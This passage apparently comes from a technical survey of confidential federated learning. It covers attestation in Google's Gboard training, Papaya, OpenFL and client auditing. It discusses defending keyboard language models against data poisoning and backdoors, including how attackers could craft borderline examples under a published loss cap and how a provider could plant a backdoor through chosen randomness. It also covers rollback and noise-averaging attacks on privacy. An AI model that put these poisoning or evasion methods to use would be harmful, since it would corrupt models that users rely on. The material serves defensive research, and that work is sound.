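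The servers use trusted execution environments, which are hardware-protected areas that hide data from whoever operates the machine. The processor encrypts the area's memory, so an administrator who copies it gets only scrambled data. Intel's SGX protects part of one application, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect a whole virtual machine.

*OpenFL* (Reina, Gruzdev and colleagues, 2021) lists three properties that federated learning needs from such hardware: it should keep the computation secret, prevent anyone from altering the code as it runs, and provide remote attestation. For attestation, the processor computes a hash of the software in the protected area. The hash is a short code that changes if the software does. The processor signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. A phone or an outside auditor can check the signature and compare the hash with one computed from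 software built from published source code. As on phones, attestation does not show that the training data is trustworthy.

### How a phone's data reaches the program

Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, set out Google's design, and Daly and colleagues described the working system in 2026. Training takes six steps:

1. The engineers write the training program in Python. They copy it into an access policy, add hashes of the server software that may run it, and publish the policy in a public log. Nobody can change or remove a log entry without leaving evidence.
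2. A phone fetches an encryption key from a key management service, which itself runs in protected hardware. The phone checks that the log contains both the service's software and the access policy.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties it cryptographically to the policy and uploads it.
4. Google starts the program on a protected machine called the root. The key service releases the decryption key only if the root's attestation matches the policy.
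5. The root shares out heavy work, such as computing gradients, among worker machines. It checks each worker's attestation first.
6. The program adds noise for differential privacy and releases the model. The engineers see only what the program releases.

Raw data therefore leaves the phone, which earlier definitions of federated learning ruled out. In their 2024 review, Daly and colleagues proposed a new definition based on clients' control over which programs may use their data. They wrote that phones' memory and computing power had become the main bottleneck for training large models.

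The key service also has to stop anyone from repeating a step to average out the noise. Suppose a program releases a total with random noise that has a standard deviation of 10. Someone who ran it 100 times, with fresh noise each time, could average the results and reduce the standard deviation to 1. The service therefore records each program's progress. If a program releases a model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206, it can restart only from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205.

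### Results for Gboard

The table compares the new system with Google's phone-based one. The noise figures are multiples of the most that one phone can contribute, with both systems set to the same privacy loss after 5,000 rounds.

| Measure | Phone-based system | Attested servers |
|---|---|---|
| Phones that contributed to a Japanese model | 8.5 million over 38 days | 17.8 million over about 6 days of uploads |
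| Noise needed, English model | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| Privacy loss (zCDP), English models in a live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Training time, English models in the live test | 2 months | 3 weeks |

Coverage improved because a phone only has to prepare and upload its data, which is quick enough that interruptions rarely stop it. Most of the available phones that did not upload had no suitable data. The server then ran 3,000 rounds of 6,500 uploads each, so it used each upload about 1.1 times on average.

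In the live test, with 3.5 million phones in each group, typing speed and the share of words that people corrected stayed about the same. This result does not support Daly and colleagues' description of the new models as more accurate.

The system has so far trained models with up to 10 million weights, and much larger models may need graphics processors. The experiments used as few as 14 machines.

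### Defences that become possible

Daly and colleagues did not test any defence against poisoning, backdoors or adversarial inputs, so the effects on defences described here are inferred from how the system works.

Memory should be much less of a constraint on servers than on phones. For a model with 10 million weights and 32 examples per batch, a simple version of per-example clipping needs about 1.3 GB for weights and gradients, which is too much for many phones but little for a server. The servers also all run the same software, so engineers don't need workarounds for operators that old phones lack.

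Adversarial training would no longer exclude people with slow phones, but it might not finish before Google's keys expire. In one example from Daly and colleagues, the keys last 30 days. If collecting the data takes six days, 24 are left for training. With ten attack steps, a run that normally takes four days could take up to 44, so the engineers would need more worker machines to finish in time.

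The server now computes every update, so an altered app can send false data but not a false update. This rules out model replacement. The program can also shorten long updates itself, which makes the slow zero-knowledge proofs unnecessary.

Quotas also become easier to enforce because the program can count the examples in each upload, but an altered app might upload many times and pose as many different phones. In the 2024 design, each phone keeps its own record of past contributions. Eichner and colleagues note that the system would need client identities before it could verify who was asking to delete data.

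The program can see individual updates, so it could run Krum or the median, but differential privacy makes Krum impractical. Hiding one phone's influence takes a similar amount of noise whether the program releases a sum of 6,500 updates or a single update chosen by Krum, and that much noise would drown out a single update.

### Filtering data that the engineers cannot read

The program can filter each phone's text before training on it. Google already runs language models on private data in a related system for analytics, according to *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025). The keyboard's engineers could probably use a language model to remove suspicious sentences.

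Eichner and colleagues explain that the privacy guarantee holds even if the processing code is secret, as long as the code handles one person's data at a time, returns one result for that person, and keeps nothing for the next. The code may also use the current model, which differential privacy already protects. A capped loss, per-example clipping and adversarial training can all meet these conditions.

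Code that sees several people's data at once can break the privacy guarantee. Suppose each person can change a total by at most 1, and the program adds enough noise to hide a change of that size. If the code replaced 100 people's values with copies of one person's value, that person could change the total by 100. Removing near-duplicates across phones has the same problem, because one person's sentence affects whether another's stays in the data. Engineers would have to work out the privacy loss of such a filter separately.

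Engineers also have to choose their defences before any phone uploads data. They can load some information later, such as a clipping threshold or a list of phrases to remove, but only if the published program is written to use it. If they learn during training that attackers are targeting a small company, they can add the company's name to the list and train again, provided the program already has a filter that reads the list, the policy allows another run, and the key has not expired. Otherwise they have to publish a new program and collect new data.

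Attackers can also read the published program. If it caps the loss, they could see that and write borderline examples that stay under the cap. Engineers can keep a list secret by loading it later, although auditors can still see how the program uses it.

Testing a defence remains difficult because the engineers cannot read the sentences that a filter removes. They could load artificial poisoned examples and have the program report a noisy measure of how well the defence works on them. The program could also compare several clipping thresholds on real data, which would be more reliable than using Wikipedia text to choose one. Daly and colleagues suggest choosing ordinary training settings with this kind of search.

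### Papaya and OpenFL

Two other systems use protected hardware but leave training to the clients. Meta's Papaya trains on phones, while Intel's OpenFL trains at organisations such as hospitals.

| | Google's 2026 system | Papaya | OpenFL with SGX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where gradients are computed | Protected servers | Ordinary phones | Protected hardware at each organisation |
| What the central protected hardware receives | Encrypted training data | A 16-byte seed from each phone | Updates |
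| What a dishonest client can still falsify | Its data | Its data and its update | Its data |

*Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen et al., 2021) uses SGX for secure aggregation. Each phone hides its update with a random mask and sends the masked update to an ordinary server. It sends the protected area only the seed that generates the mask. Once enough phones have reported, the protected area regenerates the masks and releases their sum, which the server subtracts from the sum of the masked updates. For 1,000 phones, the seeds take up 16 kB, and sending them avoids copying 1,000 updates of 20 MB each into the protected area, which would take about 6.5 seconds.

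The phones do not need to exchange masks, so they can train at different times. In tests on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones, training this way was up to five times as fast as training in rounds. It also kept data from slow phones, which often hold the most examples. For users with the most data, perplexity (lower is better) was 73.2 when the server discarded late updates and 38.5 when phones trained independently, in about the same total time. A defence that slows training should therefore exclude fewer phones in Papaya, as long as the phones still finish within its four-minute limit.

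But Papaya's protected area never receives the updates, so it cannot shorten or compare them. An altered app could still attempt model replacement. Huba and colleagues also left differential privacy for future work.

Intel's *Deploy Federated Learning More Securely with OpenFL* describes an OpenFL demonstration in which each organisation votes on a training plan. A central service, the governor, then uses attestation to check that every participant is running the agreed code. In the earlier example of banks training a fraud detector, a dishonest bank that removed gradient clipping from its script would fail this check.

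Parvanov and Shah, who work at Intel, present attestation as a protection against participants who poison a model by changing the code. Attestation does not stop participants from poisoning the data. OpenFL uses a hash to check that each site's data matches the plan, but a bank could poison its data before registering it. Parvanov and Shah note that sharing and regularly checking the attestation certificates still involves manual work.

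*ExclaveFL* (2024) brings similar protection to NVIDIA's FLARE by running every training and aggregation task in virtual machines protected by AMD's hardware.

### Weaknesses of the hardware

Google's design depends on the hardware keeping its secrets, and Eichner and colleagues leave several kinds of attack out of scope:

- **Physical attacks.** Someone with access to the machine could, for instance, read the signals between the processor and the memory. Eichner and colleagues knew of no remedy.
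- **Side channels.** The operator cannot read the protected memory but may learn something from which parts the program uses, how long it runs or how much data it sends. With AMD's hardware, the operator may also be able to tell whether the encrypted contents of a memory location have changed.
- **Flaws in the processor or software.** Cybernetica's *An Overview of Vulnerabilities and Mitigations of Intel SGX and Intel TDX* (2025) reviews known problems in Intel's products. Intel and Google have since worked together to strengthen TDX, as Valamehr (2026), in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, describes.

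Protected hardware also lacks a reliable clock. An operator who supplies false times could keep data readable after its key should have expired.

A successful attack on the servers could expose more than one on the phone-based system, because the servers hold users' training data instead of updates. It would help less with poisoning, because someone who types hostile sentences into the keyboard gains nothing from a weakness in Google's servers unless they can also break into them.

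In OpenFL, the weaknesses matter more for poisoning because the organisation that might tamper with the code also owns the machine and can open it up. Attestation should stop a bank employee who edits a script, but it offers less assurance against a bank with the skill and motive to attack its own hardware.

### Auditing by clients

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) addresses a dishonest server that copies or restores an old state of the protected area. Suppose one phone's update is 7 and the program adds noise of 4. The server first runs a round with that phone and several accomplices that send zero, and gets 11. It then restores the earlier state and repeats the round with only the accomplices. If the noise is the same, the server gets 4 and can subtract it from 11 to recover the phone's update.

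Google guards against this with a group of protected machines that keep a shared record. Takagi and Hasegawa object that such systems need complex code and may be unable to recover if most of the machines fail. They propose using one protected machine and asking randomly chosen clients to check each round:

1. The protected machine produces signed evidence of its code and its current state.
2. Each auditor checks the evidence and signs it, unless it has already signed for that state.
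3. The machine continues only if enough auditors sign.

Let $n$ be the number of auditors, $c$ the number who are corrupt, and $\tau$ the number of signatures required. Running two versions of a round takes $2\tau$ signatures. Honest auditors sign once and corrupt ones can sign twice, so the attack needs

$$2\tau \le n + c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad c \ge 2\tau - n$$

With 129 auditors and 86 required signatures, for example, the server would need at least 43 corrupt auditors. If 10% of all clients are corrupt, a random group of 129 contains about 13 corrupt clients.

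Takagi and Hasegawa calculate that 129 auditors per round are enough when 10% of clients are corrupt and 10% drop out. Their calculation covers 10,000 rounds with 10 million clients, and limits the chances of a privacy failure and of an interruption to one in 100 million each. Each auditor downloads about 5 kB and sends back 64 bytes. On average, about one client in eight would have to audit a round during the run.

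The number of auditors rises quickly when fewer clients are available, because the server chooses the pool from which the machine draws them. Every client must also first confirm the same list of participants, which would be difficult with millions of anonymous phones. The method protects clients from a dishonest server but does not detect poisoned data.

### Could a hosted training service offer the same proof?

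It is unclear whether any fine-tuning API gives its customers comparable proof. Daly and colleagues name three large services that process users' requests in protected hardware: Apple's Private Cloud Compute, Google's Private AI Compute and Meta's Private Processing. All three run finished models rather than train new ones for customers.

A customer with its own training code and an open-weight model could build something similar on rented virtual machines that support attestation. The ticket company could then check that the machine was running the company's script, including any training defences, and the hardware would hide the company's tickets from the provider.

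A provider with a closed model could adapt Google's approach. It could publish a training program that includes a defence such as Antibody, then load the secret weights when the program starts. Attestation would show customers that the defence ran, without the repeated computation that a proof of training needs. The program should also generate its random numbers inside the protected hardware, so that the provider could not choose them to plant a backdoor.

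Model size is an obstacle. The 7-billion-weight model in the Antibody experiments is 700 times as large as the largest model Google has reported training in its system. Training it would need graphics processors that support attestation, and in 2024 Eichner and colleagues described these as very limited.
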